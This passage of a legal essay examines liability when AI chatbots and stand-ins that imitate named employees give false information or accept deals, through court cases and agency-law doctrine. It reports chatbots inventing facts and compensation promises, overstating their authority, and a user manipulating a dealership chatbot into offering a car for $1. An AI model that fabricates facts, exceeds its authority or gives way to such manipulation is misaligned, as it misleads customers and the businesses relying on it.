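In LG München I (2026), a publishing house and one of its subsidiaries sued Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. When someone typed the publisher's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam." The resulting overview began with "Ja" ("yes") and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, including subscription traps. The main source it listed, a law firm's article about a different business, mentioned neither publisher.

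Google argued that it was only displaying information from other websites, so it should have to act only after someone notified it of an obvious violation. German courts have long given search engines that protection, because nobody can check the whole internet before listing it. The Munich court held that the protection did not cover the overviews. Google's system had arranged the material under its own headings, added advice and made allegations that none of the linked pages contained, so the judges treated the overview as Google's own statement.

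They also pointed out that the publishers could not sue the linked websites over an allegation those websites had never made. If Google were not responsible for it either, the publishers would have had no one to sue unless the falsehood was obvious.

The court granted the publishers most of what they wanted through an interim injunction, a temporary order that can precede a full trial. The judgment is dated 28 May 2026, although *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) dates the ruling to Friday 12 June. It also reports that Google said it would appeal. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) calls the falsehood "ordinary enough" and finds the theory of liability more interesting.

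Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court dismissed trade mark and unfair competition claims over AI-generated search texts. The applicant in LG Berlin II (2026) had argued, much as the Munich publishers did, that the operator controlled both the algorithms and how the results appeared. According to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the judges thought users understood the texts as summaries of other people's websites, for which the operator supplied only the technical framework.

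The two decisions do not directly contradict each other, because the claims were different. The law firm SKW Schwarz sees in both the principle that an operator answers for output that people understand as the operator's own statement. That test is unfavourable to anyone who runs a stand-in. When Ana's stand-in tells a supplier how the firm pays its bills, it is not summarising anyone else's website, and the supplier has no reason to think that it is.

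### The promise of 100,000 yuan

A Chinese court reached a result that looks much friendlier to companies. In June 2025, a user asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When the user objected, the chatbot insisted it was right and offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) in compensation if the information proved false. After the user showed it the university's own admissions information, it admitted the mistake and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there, but for only 9,999 yuan.

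The court dismissed the claim, apparently by late December 2025, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) cites an announcement of 29 December 2025 in which the court said the judgment had already taken effect, although Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the dismissal to January 2026. The full text of the judgment was still not public in February 2026, so what follows relies on reports of it.

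The user argued that the company had to keep the chatbot's promise. According to Song and Wu (2026), in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, a report in the Chinese legal press, the court had four reasons for disagreeing:

- An AI system is not a legal person, so it could not be the company's agent, representative or messenger.
- The company had not used the system to make or pass on a promise of its own.
- Nothing in ordinary social expectations or business practice made it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise.
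- There was no evidence that the company had ever said it would be bound by what the system generated.

Only the point about legal personality would apply to every chatbot. The others depend on what the company did and what the user could sensibly believe. A general-purpose chatbot that invents its developer's compensation policy during an argument is an odd source for a promise, but people do take such offers seriously. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes an AI system that offered a security guard 100,000 yuan for his poetry and proposed a date to sign the contract.

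The user also claimed compensation for the false information itself. The court held that the company would have to pay only if it had been at fault, and refused to apply the stricter rules for defective products. It reasoned that a chatbot is a service with no fixed purpose to test its quality against, and that its provider can only partly predict or control what it generates. It added that the stricter rules might hold back the industry.

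The company had given prominent warnings and used common techniques to improve accuracy, such as having the system look up information before answering, and the judges thought that was enough care. The claim would have failed even if the company had been careless, because the user had not proved any loss or shown that the invented campus affected any decision about where to apply.

| Decision | What the system stated | Legal ground | Result | Standing |
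|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt*, Canada, February 2024 | Passengers can claim a lower fare after travelling | Negligent misrepresentation | Airline must pay $812.02 | Small-claims tribunal; the airline said it would comply |
| Hangzhou, China, December 2025 | A university has a campus that does not exist; the user will get 100,000 yuan if this is wrong | Binding promise; liability for fault | Claim for 9,999 yuan dismissed | Final |
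| Hamm, Germany, May 2026 | Two directors are medical specialists | Unfair competition | Company must stop and pay €260 | Not final in June 2026 |
| Munich, Germany, May 2026 | Publishers use dubious practices | Harm to a company's reputation | Google must stop, for the most part | Interim order; Google said it would appeal |
| Berlin, Germany, June 2026 | Search texts that used trade marks | Trade marks and unfair competition | Claims dismissed | Regional court |

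The German and Chinese claimants sought different remedies, so these results don't show that Chinese law protects companies and German law does not. The German claimants asked for injunctions, which in the Hamm and Munich cases did not require proof of fault or financial loss. The Hangzhou user sought money and had to prove both. *Moffatt* is the only one of the five cases in which a claimant proved carelessness and loss and received compensation, so it is the closest model for the supplier who lost €3,000.

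### California and the autonomy defence

Air Canada and Aesthetify both tried to distance themselves from their chatbots. A California statute now bars one version of that argument. Under Assembly Bill 316, now California Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which calls it "narrow but targeted".

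The rule is narrow because it removes a defence without creating a new right to compensation. A claimant still has to prove every part of an ordinary claim, and the defendant can still argue that something else caused the loss or that nobody could have foreseen it. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the defendant can also present evidence that other people were partly at fault.

If a California firm's stand-in misquotes a delivery date and the customer sues, the firm cannot defend itself by saying that the model made up the date on its own. It can argue that the customer had the right date in a signed contract and should have checked it. Banned and permitted defences may be hard to separate in practice, because a firm that says it could not have foreseen an answer will often be relying on the model's unpredictability. Courts will have to decide when evidence about foreseeability amounts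 to the banned defence.

The statute is also about harm. It gives little help to a claimant who wants a court to enforce a promise, because that claim depends on whether the parties made a contract.

### What a general warning does

Many AI systems carry a small-print disclaimer that they can make mistakes. Courts have given these disclaimers some weight, but not nearly enough to let firms deploy stand-ins with very little legal risk.

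Aesthetify relied on the idea behind these warnings, arguing that people know chatbots make errors and check what they read, so the false titles could not have affected anyone's choice of clinic. The Hamm judges replied that general experience does not show this. In their view, many consumers especially trust computer-generated answers because they think machines make fewer mistakes than people. They added that Aesthetify would hardly have put a chatbot on its website if it had expected customers to distrust it.

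The court gave no evidence for its claim about public trust. By 2026 many people had seen a chatbot get something wrong, and a survey might have supported either side. The court's point about Aesthetify's own behaviour is more convincing, because a company that offers a chatbot as a source of information has little basis for saying that nobody should have believed it.

Google made a similar argument in Munich, and the judges there were willing to accept more of it. They allowed that users might well know not to trust AI blindly and could follow the links. But the chance to disprove a statement by further research does not normally excuse the person who made it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, since many people read no further. The judges also noted that nothing in the overview itself indicated that it might be unreliable, and that readers had to click on three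 dots to find more information about it.

In Hangzhou, warnings did help the company. The judges counted the warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window as part of the care the company had taken. In a comment published with Song and Wu's report, Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, says the user agreement was another reason not to treat the promise as the company's. But a general notice is not always enough, because the court also expected providers to give clear warnings at the right moment when an answer could affect something important.

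The best explanation for the difference is who was in a position to know the answer. The Chinese developer could not check in advance what its chatbot would say about every university in the country. Aesthetify knew its own managing directors' qualifications, and Air Canada knew its own refund policy. A general warning is reasonable when the provider knows little more than the user does. But when the question is about the provider's own business, the provider is using the warning to ask the customer to check something it could have got right itself.

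Specific warnings should work better. With a warning such as "This assistant cannot confirm payment terms, which are in your contract", suppliers know what the assistant cannot confirm and where to look, so a supplier who ignores it is at fault. None of the five courts had to rule on a warning like that. The warning would also have to match how the firm behaves, but Ana's firm told its suppliers to ask the stand-in anything they would ask her.

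### From a company chatbot to a named person

The company chatbots in these cases spoke for a business, not as a particular person. Hamm comes closest because the chatbot made false statements about two named people, Dr Rick and Dr Nick, but it did not speak as them. If it had used their faces and told patients "I am a specialist", the false claim would probably have been more persuasive. The court's reasons for holding Aesthetify responsible would have been the same, since the company would still have chosen and controlled the system.

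The cases give some support to holding an organisation responsible when its AI stand-in gives false information, at least about the organisation's own affairs. They offer very little guidance on the liability of the person whose name the stand-in uses. No court ordered an individual to pay for what a chatbot had written, and nobody in these cases asked for that.

They also leave open how a named person affects reasonable reliance. A supplier may trust an answer about payment terms more when it comes under the purchasing director's name, because she would know. That should help the supplier, but the firm could reply that everyone knew this was an imitation and that the supplier should have put such an important question to Ana herself. Which argument wins will probably depend on how the firm introduced the stand-in. The firm's reply would be reasonable if it had presented the stand-in as a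 convenience for routine questions, but would seem weak if it had told suppliers to ask the stand-in anything.

### The supplier's €3,000

To test the supplier's claim, suppose Ana's firm pays its suppliers 60 days after delivery, but the stand-in said 30. The supplier counted on being paid after 30 days, ran short, and paid €3,000 in overdraft charges while it waited.

Under the test in *Moffatt*, the supplier could easily prove the false statement, especially with a copy of the chat. The firm was probably careless too. Payment terms are among the first things a supplier would ask a purchasing director about, just as a patient would ask about a surgeon's qualifications, so the firm should have tested those answers before it let suppliers use the system. Evidence that it had loaded the correct terms and checked the replies might persuade a court that took the Hangzhou approach to fault. But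 the Hamm judges thought Aesthetify should have guarded against an invented answer, even though its website contained no false titles.

The firm's duty of care is less certain than Air Canada's was. Rivers found a duty between a company and a consumer, while this supplier is a business that sells to the firm, so a court might expect the supplier to protect its own interests. The supplier would answer that the firm chose this channel for such questions and invited suppliers to use it.

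The supplier could lose on reliance. Moffatt could have found the right policy by following a link, and Rivers still thought it reasonable to trust the chatbot. A supplier that signed a contract saying "60 days" has a weaker case than Moffatt because it agreed to that term. It would need a reason to think the terms had changed, such as having asked the stand-in about exactly that. Relying on the stand-in would be much more reasonable if the supplier was new and had nothing in writing.

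If the claim succeeds, the supplier can recover the loss that the wrong answer caused, but it does not gain a right to be paid within 30 days in future. If the supplier would have paid €1,000 of the overdraft charges anyway because another customer was also late, it can recover only €2,000.

An order like the one in Hamm would stop the firm from repeating the error but would not compensate this supplier. In California, the firm could not blame the stand-in's autonomy, but it could argue that the supplier should have read its contract. The supplier's prospects therefore depend mostly on its own paperwork. If no written terms contradict the stand-in, the supplier has a good claim against the firm for the €3,000. If it signed a contract that said 60 days and never asked whether the terms had changed, it may well have to bear the loss itself.

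## How far a stand-in can commit someone to a deal

To make Ana Brandt's firm honour the €38,000 order, the supplier has to show that the stand-in's acceptance made a contract. If a human assistant had accepted the order, that would depend on whether the assistant had authority to commit the firm. Software cannot be an agent in law, but the tests for a human agent are the best guide to the facts a court would consider.

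### Actual authority

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority to take an action if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to take it. Kleinberger (2011) explains in a textbook on agency that the agent must really hold that belief, and that it must be a reasonable reading of the principal's words or conduct. The third party's knowledge is irrelevant, so a seller can rely on actual authority that it discovers only after the deal.

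Authority is express when the principal spells it out. Implied authority covers whatever else the task needs or usually involves. In Desai and Riedl's example, an assistant has to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant can probably choose the most expensive courier, even though nobody has mentioned couriers.

Implied authority can cover some documents in a transaction but not others. Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025) reprints *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises* (2009), in which a son signed the papers for his mother's admission to a nursing home. The Supreme Court of Nebraska held that he had authority to sign the documents the home required, but not an optional agreement to take disputes to arbitration. Because the home wanted to enforce that agreement, it had to prove he had authority to sign it. Ana's supplier would likewise have to prove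 that the firm had authorised the order.

An express limit overrides implied authority. Software that deals with suppliers may normally have some power to place orders, but Ana's firm set a cap of €10,000, and an order for €38,000 far exceeds it.

The firm could lose its cap by not enforcing it. Kleinberger describes a garage owner who knows that her mechanics give regular customers a 10% discount and has never objected. Her silence gives them actual authority to continue. If managers at Ana's firm read the stand-in's logs, saw it agreeing to orders of €15,000 and let them all go through, the supplier could argue that the firm had raised the limit. To prove this, the supplier would need the logs, which the firm holds.

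### Apparent authority

The leading English case on apparent authority is *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964). The board of a property company let one director act as managing director, although it had never appointed him. He hired architects, and the company refused to pay them. The Court of Appeal held the company to the contract because the other directors had known what he was doing, and a managing director usually has the power to hire architects.

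Lord Justice Diplock set out four conditions in that case. The Privy Council's *East Asia Company Ltd v PT Satria Tirtatama Energindo* (2019) restates them. A third party has to show that:

- Someone represented, in words or by conduct, that the agent had authority to make this kind of contract.
- Whoever made the representation had actual authority to manage the company's business, either generally or in that area.
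- The representation led the third party to make the contract.
- The company's constitution did not prevent it from making such a contract or from letting the agent make it.

Under the shorter American rule in the Restatement, a third party must reasonably believe that the agent has authority, and must be able to trace that belief to the principal's manifestations, meaning words or conduct that show what the agent may do. That wording doesn't mention loss. But the Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency* (2025), a model instruction for juries in federal courts in the western United States, requires the party claiming apparent authority to prove that it relied on the principal's conduct to its detriment. A supplier whose order is cancelled before it has bought materials or turned away other work might therefore win under the Restatement but lose under the jury instruction. In English law, entering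 into the contract counts as sufficient reliance.

In both American and English law, the appearance of authority has to come from the principal, so an agent cannot create it by claiming to have authority.

The *East Asia* case shows how strict this rule is. A Bermuda company's only asset was its shares in a geothermal energy business. One of its three directors, Edwin Joenoes, signed an agreement to sell the shares to an Indonesian company, PT Satria, for US$2 million, payable only after a power plant was running. PT Satria had inspected the seller's bye-laws and knew that the board had to make such a decision. PT Satria's director admitted that he had never seen a document authorising Joenoes to sell and had gone ahead because he trusted him.

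The Privy Council, the London court that hears final appeals from Bermuda, held that the seller was not bound because it had done nothing to suggest that Joenoes could sell its only asset. PT Satria had also relied on what Joenoes said about himself, and the judges treated that alone as enough to rule against it.

If a stand-in writes "I am authorised to approve this", that does not prove it has the authority. This rule suits language models particularly well because a persistent user can get one to write almost anything.

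The Privy Council mentioned a narrow exception. A principal can hold someone out as the person who tells outsiders what it has approved, even if that person cannot approve anything. This may matter a lot for stand-ins. If Ana's firm had told suppliers to check with the stand-in whether an order had gone through, the reply "Ana has approved your order" would carry weight because the firm had made the stand-in its source for that information.

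### Whether a name, a face and a channel are enough

No court appears to have decided whether presenting software as a particular person is a manifestation that it can do what that person does. Older cases do establish that a party's conduct can be enough to bind it. Maitland Chambers' *Racing UK Ltd v Doncaster Racecourse Ltd* (2004) summarises a dispute over an agreement signed by the chief executive of a racecourse company, who had no actual authority to commit the local council. The agreement still bound the council because its conduct had suggested that the chief executive could sign.

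Someone who regularly acts through a go-between can also be bound by the go-between's deals. RPC's *Hidden owners, ostensible authority and the Duomatic principle* describes a case in which a company owner kept out of sight and acted through a go-between. When the go-between betrayed him, the owner could not deny the go-between's authority, because the owner's own pattern of conduct had created it.

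Ana's name and face show a supplier whom the software imitates, but they are weak evidence that it can buy steel. A video in which a synthetic Ana welcomes new suppliers would have both without suggesting any such authority. Her job title is stronger evidence, because suppliers know roughly what a purchasing director can do. The channel probably matters most. If Ana has always confirmed orders from a particular address and the stand-in now answers from it, a supplier can point to years of the firm's own conduct.

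The firm can reasonably reply that it told suppliers to *ask* the stand-in anything they would ask Ana, and that asking is different from ordering. People who ring an information line do not normally think the person who answers can sign contracts. But "Will you take 40 tonnes at this price?" is also something a supplier would ask Ana, and the firm, which chose the wording, could have added that only a signed purchase order would bind it.

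The supplier has the better argument if the stand-in answers as Ana in the place where she usually makes deals. The supplier's case would be much weaker if the firm had put the stand-in on a help page about becoming a supplier.

Who set up the stand-in also matters. Under the second *Freeman* condition, the representation must come from someone with power to manage that part of the business. A trainee who connects the software to Ana's mailbox without permission cannot make that representation for the firm, but managers who find out and leave the software running may make it by their silence.

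The private cap does not change this, because the supplier did not know about it. Thomson Geer's *Agency reimagined* (2026) gives the same rule for Australia.

### When it is unreasonable to believe the offer

Even a clear manifestation of authority does not help a third party who should have known that the authority was missing. Judges disagree about how much a third party must check, which matters most to a supplier who is honest but careless. In *Akai v Kasikornbank* (2010), Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal held that a third party could rely on appearances unless its belief was dishonest or irrational, and several English judges followed that decision. In *East Asia* the Privy Council preferred a stricter rule, though it did not need to settle the point to decide the case. Under that rule, a third party loses if it fails to make the inquiries a reasonable person would have made.

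The terms of a deal can be a warning that the agent lacks authority to make it. The Privy Council cited Lord Scott's point that someone who knows a transaction is against the principal's commercial interests will find it very hard to claim they thought the agent had authority.

In the best-known example involving a chatbot, a ChatGPT-based chatbot on the website of a car dealership in Watsonville, California, agreed to sell a new 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. According to the AI Incident Database, a user called Chris Bakke had first told it to agree with anything the customer said, however ridiculous, and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer. Landymore reports in *Car Dealership Disturbed When Its AI Is Caught Offering Chevys for $1* that the offer was not binding and that the vendor, Fullpath, shut the chatbot down.

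Bakke would have failed any version of the test. The price was absurd, and the words "legally binding" were no evidence of what the dealership had approved, because he had dictated them himself.

The British case is less clear-cut. In February 2026 the owner of a small online business asked for legal advice on Reddit after a customer haggled with the shop's chatbot. dev.ua reports that the customer got 25% off, then 80%, and threatened to sue when the owner tried to cancel the order for £8,000 worth of goods. If £8,000 was the price before the discount, the customer would have paid £1,600.

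Hinojosa adds in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that the haggling reportedly took an hour. The chatbot then generated a coupon code, which the ordering system rejected. The customer paid a deposit anyway and typed the code into the order comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

Hinojosa argues that apparent authority should generally hold businesses to their chatbots' promises. That argument is persuasive for the initial 25% discount. Shops often give discounts of that size, and a customer who asked once and got a working code would have had a good claim. By the end of the hour, though, this customer had good reason to think that the chatbot was giving way to pressure, and the rejected code was another reason to ask a person.

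Neither dispute appears to have led to a judgment. A human sales assistant's promise would probably not have been binding on the same facts, so the two incidents show little about chatbots specifically.

Believable offers are better tests of how far a stand-in can commit someone to a deal. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, describes one that a car dealer would not honour. KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* reports another dispute, in which Robert Brown asked his home warranty company to replace a failing air conditioner. He turned down an offer that would have cost him $1,800 and asked instead for the maximum payout of $3,000, which he understood his contract to allow. The reply in the chat window accepted his request, and later messages assured him that payment was on its way.

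When no money came, an employee told Brown that the company had been using an AI system for about a week and that it was "miscommunicating to people". The company refused to pay, then changed its mind after the television station contacted it. No court considered the case, but Brown had used the company's own channel to ask for something he thought he was entitled to, didn't know he was talking to a machine, and had no reason to doubt the answer.

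### Estoppel

A principal who has made no manifestation can still be liable for letting a false belief take hold. Section 2.05 of the Restatement calls this estoppel, which stops someone from denying what they led another person to believe. The third party must show that it justifiably changed its position, to its detriment, because it believed the deal was on the principal's account. It must also show that the principal either caused that belief intentionally or carelessly, or knew of it and did not take reasonable steps to correct it.

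The line between estoppel and apparent authority varies by jurisdiction. English judges treat apparent authority as a kind of estoppel. The South Dakota Legislature's *Ostensible authority defined* calls apparent authority "ostensible authority" and includes carelessness in its definition.

Estoppel can bind a firm to a deal made by a stand-in it never meant to launch. Suppose Ana's firm leaves a test version on its website without announcing it, and three suppliers place orders through it. Managers notice on Tuesday and do nothing. On Thursday a fourth supplier gets an acceptance and spends €20,000 on steel. That supplier could argue estoppel even though the firm never told it anything, because the firm knew suppliers were being misled and could have taken the page down. The claim would fail if the supplier had not yet spent or given up anything.

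### Ratification

If the principal approves a deal afterwards, it takes effect as if an agent had made it with actual authority, according to the Restatement's definition in the American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third of Agency* (2018).

A party relying on ratification must show that the principal knew what it was approving. The Ninth Circuit's *Ratification*, another model jury instruction, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" made with full knowledge of all relevant events. The person who acted must also have been an agent or have claimed to be one. In the 2018 case, a consumer sued three lenders and two marketing companies over an unlawful text message sent by another business. Four of the companies could not have ratified the message because the sender was not their agent and had not claimed to be. The sender was the fifth company's agent, but that company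 did not know of the violation and had no information that should have made it investigate.

According to Page, in *What Amounts To Ratification*, a principal who keeps the benefits of an unauthorised contract with full knowledge of the material facts ratifies it, even without expressly approving it. But whoever approves a contract must have the power to do so. In *East Asia*, Joenoes and a fellow director tried to approve the sale at a board meeting that only they attended. The approval was invalid, partly because they stood to receive more than US$500,000 from the deal and had not disclosed that interest to the company.

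Ratification is an awkward basis for everyday business. Patel (2026) objects in *Law Of Agency And AI Agent* that it leaves everyone unsure whether a deal made by AI is binding until the principal accepts or rejects it. The uncertainty is worse for the supplier, because the firm will gladly approve the stand-in's order if steel prices rise but can deny that the stand-in had authority if they fall.

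### Passing a power on to a machine

Ana's firm runs the stand-in and gave the system its limited role directly, so Ana delegated nothing to it. This would be different if she had set up the stand-in herself to handle her email.

Under section 3.15 of the Restatement, an agent needs actual or apparent authority to appoint a subagent to do part of the agent's work. A subagent has to be a person, so a stand-in cannot be one. A better question is whether Ana's own authority covers using this tool for this purpose.

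Ana can order by email or have software reorder bolts whenever stock falls below 5,000, because she has already decided what to buy and when. But a stand-in that works out whether €38,000 is a good price makes the decision in her place. The firm gave Ana the power to buy because it trusted her judgement, so she probably has no actual authority to hand over that decision unless the firm permits it or at least knowingly accepts it.

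The supplier may still win. Ana has actual authority to buy goods for up to €50,000, so if she tells suppliers that her stand-in can confirm orders, her representation arguably satisfies the second *Freeman* condition. The firm would then be bound to the supplier, but it could take the matter up with Ana, since an agent has a duty to stay within her actual authority.

### Reaching the same result without an agent

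All these tests assume that a person acted for the principal. Actual authority requires the agent to hold a belief about what the firm wants, which a stand-in cannot do. The Restatement's definition of apparent authority mentions an agent "or other actor", which seems broad enough to include software, but section 3.05 says that "any person" may have the power to affect someone else's legal relations. Hinojosa thinks that existing doctrine covers chatbots without being extended. That conclusion seems hasty, and a firm's lawyer would certainly contest it.

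The supplier can rely on the objective theory of contract, under which a reasonable person's reading of the messages decides whether there was an agreement. The Privy Council adds that this person has all the background knowledge reasonably available to the parties at the time. The supplier would argue that it made the firm an offer, and that the firm's own system replied with a message any reasonable supplier would have read as the firm's acceptance. This argument doesn't involve an agent, so nobody has to prove an agent's authority.

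The same facts decide the case either way. The firm's introduction of the stand-in, which would count as a manifestation in agency law, now helps establish what the message meant. If the supplier knew about a cap, it could not reasonably have taken the message as a final acceptance. An absurd price suggests a mistake. The stand-in's own claim to have authority is still weak evidence, because a reasonable reader would look to what the firm had said and done.

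A new promise can replace ratification just as easily. If Ana reads the chat and writes "we'll honour this", she has made a promise for the firm herself, so it no longer matters whether a person can ratify what software did.

Agency law and the objective theory can still give different results when a message looks like a firm's acceptance but comes from someone too junior to give it. Agency law takes the sender's rank into account, so a court that uses the objective theory should treat what the supplier knew about Ana's position as part of the message's context.

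### Ana's €38,000 order

On the original facts, the cap rules out actual authority. Patel's account of Indian law suggests a compromise. Under the Indian Contract Act, a principal whose agent exceeds its authority is bound by the authorised part of the deal if that part can be separated from the rest. If the order was for 38 identical pumps at €1,000 each, the supplier might try to hold the firm to ten of them, but it could not do this if the order was for a single machine. The supplier should have little need for this argument, though, because the same Act binds a principal whose words or conduct led an outsider to believe that the agent had authority.

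The supplier's best argument is apparent authority, or the objective reading of the messages. The firm gave the stand-in Ana's name, linked it to her job and invited suppliers to use it in her place. Ana could have signed an order of that size, and the supplier did not know about the cap. The firm is probably bound unless something in their earlier dealings should have made the supplier pause. The most likely warning sign is a missing purchase order. If every earlier deal had ended with a numbered one from the firm's ordering system, a careful supplier would have asked for one this time.

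If the firm is bound and refuses the goods, the supplier can claim what the deal was worth to it. Suppose making and delivering the parts would have cost the supplier €31,000. If the supplier hears of the refusal before starting work, it has lost its €7,000 profit. If it has already made parts that nobody else can use, it has lost the full €38,000 price, less anything it saves on delivery.

**A supplier that knew of the €10,000 cap** would almost certainly lose, because it could not reasonably believe that the stand-in had power to accept the order and would not be justified in spending money in reliance on the reply. A reply saying that Ana had personally approved the order might help the supplier if the firm had made the stand-in its channel for announcing approvals, but a supplier that knows the cap has an obvious reason to ring her. The case is harder if the supplier received a notice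 of the cap but never read it. On the approach in *Akai*, it might be protected as long as it was honest and its belief was not irrational. On the Privy Council's approach, it would lose if a reasonable supplier would have read the notice.

**The order was for €70,000.** Ana could not have signed this order herself, and the firm would be right that her imitation has no more actual authority than she does. But her €50,000 limit is also internal, and the supplier's case depends on the power that purchasing directors in similar firms usually have. If the supplier had sold the firm €60,000 loads of steel on Ana's approval alone, it could reasonably think she had the power to approve €70,000 too. Its case would be weak if its previous orders had been for about €5,000, or if the larger ones had always carried a second signature. Ana could not ratify the deal herself, since she would need approval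 from someone with a higher limit.

Suppose instead that the firm was selling, and its stand-in sold the supplier surplus steel worth €38,000 for one euro. The supplier could not enforce the sale, even if it had never heard of the cap and had done nothing to trick the software. No sensible firm sells at that price, and a buyer who sees an obvious mistake cannot take advantage of it. A price of €30,000 would be different, because firms often sell surplus stock at a discount to clear space.

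**The firm accepted delivery.** Whether this ratifies the order depends on who knew about it. Page, in *Necessity Of Full Knowledge Of Facts*, says that a principal that delivers goods under a contract its agent made does not ratify the contract unless it knew of it. The same should apply to receiving goods. If warehouse staff unload the parts with the rest of the morning's deliveries, they have not approved the order. If Ana then reads the chat, sees the price and sends the parts to the production line, the firm has ratified the order, and the cap no longer matters. If she doesn't want the parts, she should reject them promptly. If the factory has used them before anyone finds out about the order, the firm will probably still have to pay, but a court could set a fair price in place of the one the stand-in agreed.

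## The named person, the organisation or the vendor

The supplier with the €38,000 order can probably hold Ana Brandt's firm to it, and the supplier that lost €3,000 may also have a good claim against the firm. A supplier that cannot get its money from the firm will consider suing Ana, because her name was on the messages, or the vendor, because its software generated them.

### Why the employee usually owes nothing

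When an employee makes a contract for an employer the other side knows about (a "disclosed principal"), the contract binds the employer, not the employee. As *Legal Relations Between Agent and Third Party* puts it, the agent "drops out of the transaction". She normally cannot sue or be sued on the contract, so Ana should owe nothing on the €38,000 order.

This protection depends on what the other side knows. According to Open Casebook's *Undisclosed Principal* (2025), an agent is liable as if she were a party when her principal is undisclosed, meaning that the other side doesn't know she is acting for anyone. She is usually liable as well if the other side knows that she represents someone but not whom.

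An agent who wants to stay out of the contract has to disclose both that she is acting for someone and who that is. *Chapter 3-12 Agency Actions*, a guide for lawyers, adds that the other side needs the principal's legal name, not just a trade name. It doesn't matter how they learn it, so a supplier who knows Ana's employer from ten years of invoices cannot claim against her just because one chat left out the company's name.

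A stand-in could easily leave out the company's name, because it is supposed to sound like a person, and people seldom mention their employer's registered name in conversation. Suppose Ana's firm put the stand-in on a messaging app as "Ana Brandt", with no company name, and the stand-in ordered parts from a new supplier. The firm could not avoid liability by staying hidden. Matheson's *Understanding the agency relationship and potential for contracting with an undisclosed principal* explains that the other side can generally sue an undisclosed principal once it comes forward, if the agent acted within her authority. The €10,000 cap would not help the firm much either, because under the American Law Institute's Restatement, an undisclosed principal cannot rely on private instructions that give an agent less authority than an outsider would reasonably have expected.

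Whether Ana would also be liable depends on what she did. A human agent is liable because she made the contract, but Ana did not make one. If the firm created the profile without her, the supplier has no act of hers to rely on. But if she opened the account herself and let the stand-in trade from it, a court could easily treat the orders as hers.

### When the named person is personally liable

People who run small companies often become personally liable by guaranteeing the company's debts. A stand-in could easily give such a guarantee. If a supplier worried about the firm's finances asked, "Will you stand behind this yourself, Ana?", a stand-in designed to be helpful might reply, "You have my word." But the supplier could not hold Ana to that without some act by Ana herself.

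Many legal systems also require a guarantee to be in writing and signed. Under section 3.02 of the Restatement, if the law requires a signed record of an agent's authority, the principal is not bound without one, although estoppel can sometimes prevent the principal from relying on that rule. Ana herself would be in the principal's position for a guarantee of this kind, and she has not signed anything.

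A person can also be liable for their own wrongful act. Business Law Today explains that, under section 7.01 of the Restatement, an agent who wrongfully harms someone is liable whether or not the principal is liable too. An employee who causes a car accident while driving for work, for example, owes the injured person compensation even if the employer also has to pay.

Ana did not write the message about payment terms, so she is not at fault just because it had her name on it. She might be at fault if she had loaded an out-of-date list of terms into the system, or had left the stand-in running after colleagues told her it was misquoting the terms. The firm would then normally be liable too, because an employer answers for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their jobs, as Open Casebook explains.

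English law gives individuals more protection against claims over careless statements. In *Williams v Natural Life Health Foods* (1998), two people bought a health-food franchise after a company gave them financial projections that proved far too optimistic. Its brochure had emphasised the managing director's experience. The company went out of business, so the buyers pursued him instead. The House of Lords held that he was not liable because he had done nothing in his dealings with them to show he was taking personal responsibility.

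The buyers' case might have looked stronger if they had spent hours talking to a stand-in that sounded like the director. Courts should still ask what the director himself did to take on responsibility. Otherwise a firm could make its employees personally liable just by copying their voices.

Professionals such as doctors and lawyers have duties separate from their employer's. A patient can often sue a doctor for careless treatment even if the doctor works for a clinic, and the doctor's professional body can also discipline him. If a doctor lets a stand-in advise patients in his name, the patient and the professional body might both ask how he checked its advice.

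In the Hamm decision on false specialist titles, the court made its order against the company, Aesthetify GmbH. Some summaries wrongly say that it held the two doctors liable, but neither had to pay anything. If the two were detained as managing directors, it would be for disobeying the order, not for what the chatbot had told patients.

### Experts who sell their own double

A self-employed expert has no employer to take on the contract. Lenny Rachitsky, for example, offers Lennybot to the public under his own name, using Delphi's software. Anyone with a claim about the bot's advice would normally bring it against him, unless he offers the bot through a company and tells users so.

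Much of that advice is hard to prove wrong. A reporter for The Straits Times asked Lennybot about starting an imaginary peanut brittle company and said her customers would be children. Lennybot replied that she was really selling to their parents. A founder who followed that suggestion and failed would have trouble showing that the advice was careless or that it caused the failure.

Just Ask Greg AI, which Greg Buzek launched in January 2026 for US$30 a month, discusses some of the same retail research that his advisory firm, IHL Group, provides to large customers. Suppose a subscriber asks how many grocery chains use a certain type of checkout, gets a figure ten times too high and spends $20,000 on spare parts it cannot sell. The subscriber has paid for a service, and contracts for services usually include a duty to take reasonable care. The seller could not easily rely on a general warning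 about AI errors, because the question concerned its own research. A clause limiting compensation to a year's fees would protect the seller better, since the subscriber would recover at most $360 if a court enforced it.

Buzek's liability would depend on who sold the subscription. If the contract is with IHL Group, the firm owes the subscriber the service, and Buzek is liable only for his own wrongs. But the name "Just Ask Greg AI" does not identify a company. An expert who trades through a company should put its legal name in the terms and on the sign-up page, because a customer who sees only a person's name and face will reasonably think the contract is with that person.

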